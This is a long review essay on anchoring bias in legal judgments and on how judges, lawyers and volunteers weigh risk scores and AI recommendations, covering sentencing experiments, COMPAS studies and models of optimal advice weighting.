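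Legal caps on damages can also act as anchors. Englich cites studies in which people awarded more when the law capped damages than when it did not. A cap meant to keep awards down may therefore increase those that would have been well below it.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, used a street address as the anchor and report that it influenced the judgments of 563 judges from many jurisdictions. Nobody could mistake a house number for a party's opinion of the case, so this rules out the objection to the $75,000 experiment. The result is somewhat surprising, because the meta-analysis found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor is random or belongs to a different dimension. Other researchers should try to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

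### Lawyers who passed sentence

German prosecutors end a trial by demanding a specific sentence, which gives experimenters a realistic anchor. InThinking, a teaching site, describes a 2001 study by Englich and Mussweiler of 19 young trial judges with an average of nine months' experience. All of them read about the same alleged rape, but the prosecutor demanded 12 months in one version of the file and 34 months in the other. The judges who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

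It could have been sensible for judges to follow a prosecutor's demand, because a prosecutor is a trained lawyer who knows the case. Englich and Mussweiler therefore ran another experiment in which the demand came from a first-year computer science student. Experienced trial judges still largely followed it. Across the experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack made the source of the number less and less relevant.

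| Source of the number | Who took part | Low and high anchor | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | Legal professionals | 1 year and 3 years | 32% longer with the high anchor |
| A demand described as random | Judges and prosecutors with 13 years' experience on average | 3 and 9 months | About 4 and 6 months |
| A throw of loaded dice | Junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | About 5 and 8 months |

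The journalist asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than the anchor. The question might hint at what the public expects, though a judge should not take sentencing advice from a journalist. The 32% figure comes from The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*.

The other two experiments removed even this hint. Participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and decided the sentence themselves. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* puts the average sentences at about four and six months, respectively.

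The participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the last experiment they threw the dice themselves and wrote the result on their own questionnaires. The dice always gave three or nine. Asked afterwards, 79% said the number had not been relevant to their decision. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives the average sentences as five months after a three and eight months after a nine.

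The people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with their first practical experience in criminal courts, according to Englich's own review. Kahneman describes them as German judges with more than 15 years of experience on average. His mistake makes the finding sound more alarming than it is, although the experienced judges and prosecutors in the other experiment did respond to a number they had been told was random.

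If we use these averages in place of medians, the anchoring index is about 0.33 for the random demand and 0.5 for the dice. We should not conclude that dice are more persuasive than a written demand or that junior lawyers anchor more than judges, because each experiment had only a few dozen participants and the two groups differed in both experience and procedure. Participants in both experiments also had to compare the number with the sentence they thought right. A judge who happens to see a number in a corridor doesn't have to make that comparison, and the meta-analysis suggests that the number would affect her less, if at all.

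Experience did not protect the German participants from anchoring. Experts in criminal law were about as susceptible as other lawyers but felt more certain of their judgments, and certainty was unrelated to how strongly people anchored. Knowledge did affect anchoring in the study of 1,968 people, because someone who knows a fact such as the length of a river doesn't need the anchor. But even an experienced judge can't know the correct sentence, because there is no agreed answer. In Englich and colleagues' research, judges who read the same shoplifting file gave anything from an acquittal to 15 months in prison.

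The first number a court hears seems to matter a great deal. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave defence lawyers the rape file with a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months and asked what sentence they would recommend. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None of them said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor. The researchers then gave each lawyer's recommendation, and the demand behind it, to a judge or prosecutor acting as the trial judge. These sentences also moved towards the prosecutor's demand, mostly because the defence recommendation had already done so. A second opinion is therefore a poor check on an anchor if the person giving it has seen the same number.

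In a later experiment, Englich and a colleague changed the order of the speeches. When the defence asked for one month before the prosecutor spoke, the sentence did not depend on whether the prosecutor demanded three months or nine. When the prosecutor went first, the usual anchoring effect returned. In another experiment, the quality of the defence's arguments did not affect the sentence, even though participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones.

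In a 2021 meta-analysis of the legal experiments, Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues concluded that anchors influence legal decisions. The German and American findings are therefore unlikely to be chance results from a few small samples. But we can't use the average effect across these experiments to estimate how much judges follow irrelevant numbers, because many of the anchors are prosecutors' demands and plaintiffs' requests, which judges have some reason to consider.

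### Hungry judges and other famous findings

Findings about irrational judges spread easily, but some do not survive scrutiny. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 decisions by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. The share of favourable decisions fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero before a meal break, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) reviews the evidence and concludes that the effect does not exist.

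The study depended on cases coming up in random order, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard spoke to court staff and found that prisoners without a lawyer usually came at the end of a session. These prisoners succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that their results held up when they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report whether the effect became smaller.

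Andreas Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. Favourable decisions took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who works for up to an hour and stops when the next case would take her past the limit. With six minutes left, she can still fit in a typical refusal but not a typical release, so the last cases before the break are mostly refusals. This assumes she can roughly estimate how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file.

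The anchoring experiments don't have this flaw, because the researchers controlled who saw which number. In the experiment with the random demand, chance decided whether a participant saw three months or nine, so the severity of the case can't explain the difference. Studies of real court files are more vulnerable. Englich cites two, which found that judges give prosecutors' requests a lot of weight. But prosecutors ask for harsher sentences when the crime is worse, and judges would punish worse crimes more severely even if they never heard the request. Researchers can adjust only for the features of the crime that the files record.

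Chatziathanasiou is particularly concerned that writers on artificial intelligence cite hungry judges to argue that courts need software. If judges decide according to when they last ate, almost any program looks like an improvement. People could use the dice experiment in the same way, and it is much better evidence of human error. But it weakens the case for a program that only advises. A judge who is swayed by dice may also be swayed by the program's mistakes, so a court can't rely on her to correct them.

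### Arbitrary numbers and informative ones

The dice experiment is easy to interpret because the right response to the dice is to ignore them. Any difference between the two groups is an error, and researchers can identify it without knowing the correct sentence. An experiment with a risk score is harder to interpret because ignoring the score could be a mistake.

We therefore can't interpret the anchoring index the same way for an informative score as for dice. Suppose that judges who see a score of 90 give estimates 30 points higher than judges who see a score of 30 for the same defendant. The index is 0.5, as it was for the dice, but some of the difference may be a reasonable response to the score. We can't isolate that part by subtracting the 0.5 found with the dice, because the result would be zero, as if the information in the score had no effect. People may also treat a number differently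 when they think it is informative. They might consider it more carefully than a throw of dice, or stop looking at the rest of the file.

The sentencing experiments also don't show whether a number made anyone's decision worse. A participant who would otherwise have given the shoplifter ten months may have moved closer to her colleagues' view after rolling a three on the dice.

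## Volunteers shown a defendant's risk score

In 2019, Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo measured the influence of an informative number by showing volunteers real and altered risk scores for the same defendants. The scores came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime within two years from 1 (lowest) to 10. Many American state courts use COMPAS or similar programs to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

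Researchers often choose COMPAS because data on it are easy to get. The news organisation ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, as part of a 2016 investigation into racial bias. Much of the later debate was about fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains that a score usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. For example, if two groups reoffend at different rates, a prediction of reoffending can't be equally reliable for both and also have equal rates of false alarms and correct detections. Vaccaro and Waldo instead studied how the score affects the person who reads it.

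### Real scores and altered scores

Vaccaro and Waldo recruited volunteers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Their first experiment tested whether seeing the score makes people better at predicting reoffending. They drew 40 Black and white defendants at random from the ProPublica data, leaving out cannabis cases because these had confused people in a pilot. A short paragraph described each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. The 225 participants gave each defendant a risk score of their own and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They earned $1 for taking part and another $2 if they got more than 65% of these predictions right.

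One group of 75 people saw only the profiles, and 54.2% of their predictions were right. A second group also saw each defendant's real COMPAS score and was right 51.0% of the time. A third group saw the score with a warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The wording followed the Wisconsin Supreme Court's recommendation in *State v. Loomis*. This group was right 53.5% of the time. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference in accuracy.

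These results are poor, since tossing a coin would give about 50% and COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time. Participants would have done much better by copying it. An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit from showing the score, but probably not a large one. The plausible effect, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.146, ranges from about seven points worse with the score to about one point better.

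The warning told people about a possible bias without telling them which scores to discount or by how much. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning. Some said they had ignored the scores, while others said they had relied on them heavily, used them as a starting point, or used them to check their own view.

In the second experiment, two groups rated the same 40 defendants, but the scores they saw were false. One group saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, with limits of 0 and 10, so a real score of 5 appeared as 2 or 8. Participants' own ratings averaged 3.88 in the low-score group and 5.96 in the high-score group, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

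The size of the effect is less clear. Vaccaro and Waldo describe the low-score group's ratings as 42.3% lower, but they seem to have divided the gap by the midpoint of the two averages. Measured against the high-score group's average, the ratings were 35% lower. They also report an average anchoring index of 0.57, which looks high. Dividing the 2.08-point gap by the distance between the two scores shown gives 0.35 if that distance was six points, and 0.52 if the limits of the scale had reduced it to four. The standard formula uses medians rather than averages, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Even an index of 0.35 means that ratings moved by about a third of the distance between the false scores.

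The score had no detectable effect in one experiment and a large effect in the other, but the same tendency to move towards a score could produce both results. The first experiment compared a real score with no score and counted correct predictions, while the second compared two false scores and averaged people's ratings. Suppose a participant would rate a defendant 5 without help and always moves halfway towards any score she sees. A real score of 6 would move her to 5.5, and she would probably make the same yes-or-no prediction as before. A lowered score of 3 would move her to 4 and a raised score of 9 would move her to 7, a gap of three points.

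Vaccaro and Waldo give a similar explanation. They cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which volunteers and COMPAS made very similar predictions, and suggest that people seldom learned anything new from the score. This explanation is incomplete, because COMPAS was right almost 11 points more often than the people who saw only profiles, so it must have disagreed with them in at least a tenth of cases. Participants may have moved their ratings without changing their predictions, or the score may have corrected some mistakes and caused about as many others, which would not show in an average.

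Like the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the second experiment had no group that saw no number, so we can't separate the effect of the low scores from that of the high ones. Vaccaro and Waldo reported its effect on ratings, not on yes-or-no predictions, so the false scores may have changed how people used the scale more than what they expected defendants to do. Participants couldn't know the scores were false, so moving towards them could have been reasonable.

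### A machine that contradicts the witnesses

An error that people could detect from the evidence in front of them would be a better test of over-reliance. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested people with such errors. They invented an AI system that assessed whether defendants were guilty, so they could decide when it would be wrong. They modelled the procedure on RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess inmates' risk of reoffending, because officials there see the software's assessment before they confirm or modify it.

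In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three cases online, one each of homicide, threats and trespassing. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. The system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

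Half of the participants saw the system's assessment first and had to confirm or modify it. Then, with the assessment no longer on the screen, they rated the probability of guilt themselves as high, medium or low. The other half did the two steps in the opposite order. Agudo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the witness statements.

| Share of participants who answered correctly | Judged before seeing the machine's answer | Judged after seeing it |
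|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, machine wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment, machine right (both of two cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Confirming or modifying the machine's wrong answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first row shows that a wrong answer did harm. People who had not yet seen it were right almost twice as often as people who had, although both groups had read the same kind of evidence. The second row shows that a correct answer helped. The 35.1% includes only people who got both cases right, so it looks very low beside the 66.2%. If success in the two cases was independent, 35.1% corresponds to about 59% per case and 63.2% to about 80%.

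On these rough figures, seeing the machine's answer first raised accuracy by 20 points when the machine was right and lowered it by 29 points when it was wrong. Because the machine was right in two cases out of three, people who saw its answer first were slightly more accurate overall, at about 65% compared with 62%. They would have done worse if the machine had been right less than about 59% of the time.

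The third row is the most surprising. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 gave the correct answer. When the 74 then saw the machine's wrong answer and could confirm or modify it, only 32 answered correctly. At least 17 people therefore abandoned a correct judgment. The remaining difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Yet only 25 of the 150 people adopted the machine's answer, 10 who had judged first and 15 who had not. There were only three possible answers, so the others who got it wrong, 32 in the first group and 35 in the second, must have chosen "medium". Someone who moves from "low" to "medium" because the machine's answer is "high" has gone halfway, a weight of advice of 0.5. Counting only full agreement with the machine would miss this influence. Agudo and colleagues conclude that they found no excessive compliance, which is true of outright agreement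 but understates how much the error mattered.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged more cases, nine in all, and rated guilt on a finer scale, from 0 to 100. The machine's assessment was wrong in three of the cases. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements to make the right answer more obvious. When the machine was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing its assessment averaged 18.1, and people who judged after seeing it averaged 28.2. When it was wrong and the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8.

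The machine's wrong answers moved judgments nine or ten points in the wrong direction, but the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale. Its correct answers moved judgments only two to four points in the right direction, which was not statistically significant. The evidence was so clear that people were already close to the right answer, so correct advice had little room to help.

Again, few people accepted the machine's three wrong assessments outright. About 21% of those who judged the cases before seeing the machine's answers accepted at least one, as did 24% of those who saw its answers first. But only 31% of the first group and 30% of the second got all three cases right when confirming or modifying the machine's assessments.

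Agudo and colleagues describe the result as a possible anchoring effect, but the machine's answers were the words "high" and "low", so people had no number to adjust from. Participants may instead have given the machine's answer some weight as evidence, or doubted their own reading of the statements. Making people judge first protected their initial judgment but did not stop them from changing it afterwards.

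Other experiments with lay people found smaller effects. In 2019, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a program's prediction and let them revise their own. *Man and machine* reports that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. If this count includes cases where person and program already agreed, the rate was higher when they disagreed. Agudo and colleagues suggest that participants rarely changed their predictions partly because they had judged first and partly because the researchers had told them the program was right only 68% of the time. The second reason seems more convincing, since many of Agudo's own participants gave up correct answers even though they had judged first.

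### Lawyers, law students and judges

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, tested 1,019 Americans in criminal justice and law, including lawyers, law students, paralegals and police officers. In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles from the same Florida data and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate, attributed at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge, or a survey of 286 "people like yourself", and could revise their own.

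In 79% of cases, respondents gave the advice a weight of less than 0.5, meaning they stayed closer to their own estimate than to the advice. They gave an algorithm's advice 6% more weight than a judge's, and a judge's about 12% more than the survey's. The true weights may be somewhat lower, because the formula uses absolute distances and so counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

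The comparison between sources is more informative than the weights themselves, because respondents received the same advice whatever its stated source. If they had only been anchoring on a number, the label should have made no difference. They moved further toward the number when they believed it came from an algorithm, so at least some of their movement depended on what they thought the number meant.

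The other two experiments show that this preference for algorithms has limits. When respondents decided whether to issue a warrant based on a facial recognition match, they relied more on an algorithm than on an eyewitness or an anonymous informant. When they recommended a sentence, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. Prosecutors' demands also strongly influenced the German lawyers and judges in the anchoring experiments.

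Respondents' stated opinions of algorithms were a poor guide to how they used them. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed all their own estimates to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave the advice no weight. A court would learn little about whether its judges defer to a risk score by asking them whether they trust it.

Unlike a COMPAS score, a language model's recommendation can come with the evidence for it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for courts that review debt claims (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). If the person sued for a debt never responds, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. For each of seven requirements, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and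 highlighted the passages in the file that supported its answer.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review real files from Los Angeles with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. Students who used the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. Accuracy rose most, from 78% to 88%, on whether the file supported the date of the last payment and the creditor had sued in time. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone, though these differences may be due to chance.

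Worledge and colleagues found that students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but tended to do slightly worse on those cases than students without it. Some over-reliance therefore remained, although students gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its mistakes.

Vaccaro and Waldo's participants got no such benefit from software that also outperformed them. The law students may have benefited because they could check the assistant's answers. A student who doubts the date it gives for the last payment can open the cited page and check, but a volunteer who doubts a COMPAS score can't look up what the defendant will do in the next two years. However, no group of students saw recommendations without citations, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from being able to check them.

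None of these experiments measured how serving judges respond to a risk score or a proposed ruling. Only 2.8% of Kennedy and colleagues' respondents (about 29 people) had experience as judges, too few for the researchers to analyse separately. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 serving trial judges in Pakistan to training with or without access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law. In districts where more judges had received both the chatbot and training in its use, courts resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly.

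But judges mainly used JudgeGPT for legal research and help with writing. Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether judges would follow a recommended outcome. Fewer appeals are also weak evidence that judges remained independent of the software, because a losing party may not know that a mistake in the ruling came from a chatbot.

### From online volunteers to courtrooms

The use of lay people may be less of a problem than it seems. In an earlier experiment by Kennedy and others on a national sample, 72% of people gave the advice a weight below 0.5, compared with 79% of the professionals. Both groups gave an algorithm's advice 6% more weight than a judge's. Professional experience seems to have made people only slightly more resistant to advice, which fits the German finding that experience did not protect lawyers from anchoring. However, the professionals were lawyers and police officers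 answering a survey, not judges deciding cases.

The short profiles are a more serious limitation. Vaccaro and Waldo's participants had only a few facts about each defendant, so the score was a large part of what they knew. *Man and machine* points out that experiments usually give people only relevant information in a consistent format, while judges also deal with police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments. A long file could reduce the score's influence by giving the judge more reasons to disagree with it. It could also increase that influence if she has only a few minutes and the score is the easiest thing to read.

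The evidence in Agudo and colleagues' experiments was also unrealistic in that every witness pointed in the same direction. The researchers chose easy cases deliberately, reasoning that if the machine could mislead people even there, the problem must be serious. Real trials usually have evidence on both sides, which would make the machine's errors harder to detect, so we might expect more deference. But a judge who has questioned the witnesses herself may be more confident in her view than someone who has read a few sentences about them.

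Nothing serious depended on the volunteers' answers. Vaccaro and Waldo's participants could lose a $2 bonus, while a judge's mistake can keep someone in jail or leave a victim in danger. A judge may also have to give reasons, and a higher court may overturn her decision. These duties could make her examine a score more carefully, or make her more likely to use it as a justification. We can learn little about fear of blame from the experiments, because nobody would hold a volunteer responsible for a released defendant's later crime.

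We can learn even less from them about the conformity that Garapon had in mind, because participants worked alone and did not know what other people had decided. COMPAS forecasts what defendants will do, so a judge who follows its score is not following other judges unless she also knows that her colleagues follow it. Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment therefore provides at least partial evidence about anchoring, but it did not test conformity.

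Kennedy and colleagues came closer to testing conformity when they told some respondents that the advice came from 286 people like themselves. If people mainly follow a number because it represents the majority's view, this advice should have been the most persuasive, but respondents gave it the least weight of the three sources. The result counts against one version of Garapon's explanation, in which judges treat the majority's view as useful information. The study didn't test whether judges would follow colleagues to avoid standing apart, because the 286 people were strangers who would never learn a respondent's answer.

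## Whether following machine advice is anchoring or reasonable updating

Moving towards a machine's estimate is a mistake only if the person moves further than the estimate justifies. Vaccaro and Waldo's volunteers moved towards altered risk scores, but they could not have known the scores were false. They may have been anchoring or updating, which means revising a belief by as much as the evidence warrants. The two can look identical to an observer, and there is a dispute over which of them one experiment measured.

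### Rastogi and colleagues' test of extra time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining new evidence with prior beliefs. Suppose the question is whether a student passed a class. A rational person multiplies her prior odds by the strength of the evidence in the file and the strength of the machine's prediction, both expressed as odds. Rastogi and colleagues add an exponent to each term:

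odds of a pass = (prior odds)^γ × (evidence in the file)^α × (machine's prediction)^β

For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as a β greater than 1, which gives the prediction too much weight. They used how often people agreed with the machine as a proxy for β, since a higher β means more agreement.

In their first experiment, 47 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether students had passed, using ten facts such as past failures, absences and parents' jobs. They also saw a statistical model's prediction based on the same facts. Before the test, they practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, although its accuracy on new students was only 66.5%. They also reversed eight of the model's correct predictions in the 36 test cases, which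 lowered its accuracy in the test to 58.3%.

Rastogi and colleagues used the reversed predictions to test whether people could reject a wrong answer when they knew enough to do so. Each participant worked through blocks of cases with time limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case, in random order. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

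The researchers then designed a scheme that gave people 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. They tested it on 479 people, this time withholding three of the ten facts from the model so that people would have information the model lacked.

| Group | Right in all 40 cases | Right when the model had low confidence and was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No machine, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
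| Machine, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Machine, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Machine, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Wrong predictions clearly made people less accurate. In the cases in the last column, people without the machine were right far more often than people under the new scheme, though both groups had 25 seconds. Extra time on its own hardly helped, which weakens the conclusion of the first experiment. This result also fits Röseler and colleagues' finding that time limits made no difference to anchoring on ordinary numbers. Only the people who also saw the model's confidence did noticeably better. No group saw the confidence without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it would have helped on its own.

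### Collins's objections

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), the behavioural economist Jason Collins argues that the prediction is better understood as a prior, a belief people hold before they weigh the rest of the evidence, and that following it is therefore not anchoring. The researchers had told participants that the model was 85% accurate, and the practice cases confirmed it. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them.

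Rastogi and colleagues' own formula supports him. If a model is 85% accurate and predicts that a student failed, the odds are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of a fail. The researchers chose the eight reversed cases from those where the model's probability for the right answer was 60% to 80%, so the odds from the file were at most 4 to 1 in favour of that answer. Anyone who drew the same odds from the file and believed the 85% accuracy figure should therefore have followed all eight reversed predictions. Participants rejected about half to two thirds of them.

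On this calculation, people gave the machine too little weight. The calculation isn't conclusive, because the formula treats the prediction and the file as separate evidence, while the model had used the same facts. Someone who knew this and trusted her own reading of the file could reasonably have rejected a prediction that contradicted it. But the results don't establish a β above 1. With the true accuracy of 58.3%, the odds from a prediction are only 1.4 to 1, so an observer who used that figure would calculate a β of about 5 for someone who had reasoned perfectly from the 85%.

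The same problem affects the second experiment. The model was right in 60% of all cases and 70% of the high-confidence ones. Half the cases were high-confidence and half were low-confidence, so it must have been right in only 50% of the low-confidence ones, no better than chance. But with the same even split, a model that is 85% accurate overall must be right in at least 70% of low-confidence cases, even if it is always right in the others. People who saw the word "low" and still believed the model was 85% accurate therefore had good reason to keep following it.

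Collins's main objection still holds, and it matters for courts. If a supplier exaggerates a tool's accuracy, rational judges will follow the tool's mistakes too often. Giving them the right figure would help more than warning them about anchoring. But his argument does not prove that nobody anchored. People could have been updating and anchoring at the same time, and the experiment had no condition that would separate the two.

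Collins also points out that a participant who disagrees with the machine has not necessarily adjusted from its answer. She may start from that answer and work away from it, or she may accept it unless she notices a clear reason not to. When the only possible answers are "pass" and "fail", both processes produce the same record. This objection also holds. The first experiment also had no group that judged the same cases without the machine under each time limit, so it can't rule out that people just make fewer mistakes when they have longer to read a file.

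His statistical objections are partly right. The researchers did not preregister the first experiment, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance, and they report only one test of the effect of time. They estimate that each extra second increases disagreement by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Over the 15 seconds between the shortest and longest time limits, the increase could be anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points. But the finding that wrong predictions lowered accuracy comes from the larger second experiment and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

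One of Collins's suspicions, that a chart in the paper may contain an error, seems unfounded. He suspects this because people rejected only about 10% of the predictions that the researchers had not reversed. About a quarter of those predictions were wrong, but they were based on the same facts that participants saw, so when a promising student unexpectedly failed, the file usually contained no sign of it.

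Finally, Collins notes that following the machine helped people when it was right, and the accuracy figures support this. The group without the machine was right in 61.9% of cases and would have agreed with the model in 62.3%, which implies that they were right in about 70% of the cases where the model was right and about half of those where it was wrong. The groups with the machine did much worse when it was wrong but had almost the same accuracy overall, so their gains when it was right must have roughly offset those losses.

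### How far a person should move

For numerical estimates, we can calculate the best response to a machine's advice. Suppose that a judge's estimates of some quantity have an error variance of 100 and the machine's have an error variance of 25. If neither is systematically too high or too low, variance is the average squared error, so the judge is typically off by about 10 points and the machine by about 5. If their errors are also independent, the most accurate combination gives the machine this weight:

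best weight = judge's variance ÷ (judge's variance + machine's variance) = 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8

A judge who starts at 40 and sees a machine score of 60 should therefore move to 56. The combined estimate has an error variance of 20, which is lower than that of either source alone. If she moves only halfway, to 50, the variance is 31.25, which is much lower than if she ignored the machine but higher than if she copied its score.

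Unlike a good machine's advice, a number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the quantity. If the judge's estimate already makes the best use of the file, giving the random number any weight will make her less accurate on average. A weight of advice of 0.5 is therefore too high for a wheel, even though it is too low for a good machine.

The answer changes if the judge and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might rely on an arrest record that makes people from heavily policed districts look more dangerous than they are. Let *c* be the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation multiplied by the two typical errors (here 10 × 5). The formula becomes:

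best weight = (judge's variance − *c*) ÷ (judge's variance + machine's variance − 2*c*)

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the machine | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance after moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 31.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 23.4 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 43.75 |

The more correlated their errors are, the less weight the judge's own estimate deserves. Under the formula, she should adopt the machine's number outright at a correlation of 0.5 and go past it at higher correlations. At 0.8, the best weight on the machine's number is 1.33, which would take her from 40 to about 67. She should overshoot because, when both err in the same direction and she errs further, the gap between their estimates shows the direction of the shared error. In practice nobody knows the correlation precisely enough to rely on this, so adopting the machine's number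 is a sensible limit.

The calculation also shows when a judge should keep some weight on her own view. If she has read an employer's letter that the software never processed, her errors will probably overlap less with the machine's. If she and the machine are equally accurate, the best weight on her own view is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, although combining the two views helps less when they share mistakes.

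These weights are best only on average. If the file shows that the score belongs to another man, the judge should ignore it, however accurate the software usually is. Researchers also can't observe a defendant's true risk, so they would have to estimate both variances from the outcomes of many cases.

### Ratings for a sitcom and for jokes

One way to look for anchoring is to keep a number the same and vary how much reason people have to trust it. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) did this with recommender systems, which predict how much a customer will like a film or product. The researchers showed the same episode of a little-known sitcom to 206 people who had not seen it before and asked them to rate it from 1 to 5. Most participants also saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had made up but presented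 as the system's prediction of how much that person would like the episode.

Some people read that "our recommender system" had predicted the rating, while others read that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. The description should make no difference if people respond only to the number, but the tentative prediction should move them less if they respond only to the information they think the number contains.

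The system described as less reliable influenced people less. In the journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect is neither purely numerical nor merely a matter of priming, in which a number brings similar ideas to mind. The effect also grew steadily with the size of the change they made to the rating. This resembles updating, since a person who gives a prediction a fixed weight will move twice as far when it is twice as far from her own view. But a person who starts at the anchor and adjusts only a fixed fraction of the way back to her own view would produce the same straight line.

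The result with the description rules out a pure response to numbers, but not a mixture of anchoring and reasonable updating. People could still reasonably give some weight to a prediction from a system described as tentative. The experiment also concerned taste, so we can't say that a viewer who gives a sitcom 3.5 stars instead of 3 has made an error.

A later study provides better evidence of anchoring because it changed how the rating was displayed while keeping its content the same. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) took real predictions of how people would rate jokes and raised or lowered them by one star. When people saw the prediction as a precise number, their own ratings were 0.80 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one, which is 40% of the two-star gap. With a display that had only two possible values, the difference was 0.45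 stars. None of the seven displays removed the effect.

In a second experiment, people saw the prediction as either a number or a graphic, and gave their own rating in the same form or the other one. Ratings after the raised and lowered predictions differed by 0.70 to 0.79 stars when the forms matched, but by only 0.49 to 0.55 stars when they did not. Anchoring on the response scale, as Frederick and Mochon describe it, explains this gap, but updating does not, because a prediction of four stars contains the same information whether the person answers with a number or on a graphic. The evidence is not strong, as the gap is only just statistically significant. The effect of about half a star that remained when the forms did not match could be either updating or anchoring.

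### People who prefer algorithms and people who avoid them

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm calculated that average. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the earlier participants.

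People also gave more weight to the algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight, but people gave it 12 points more. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found a similar but smaller preference for algorithms among lawyers and police officers.

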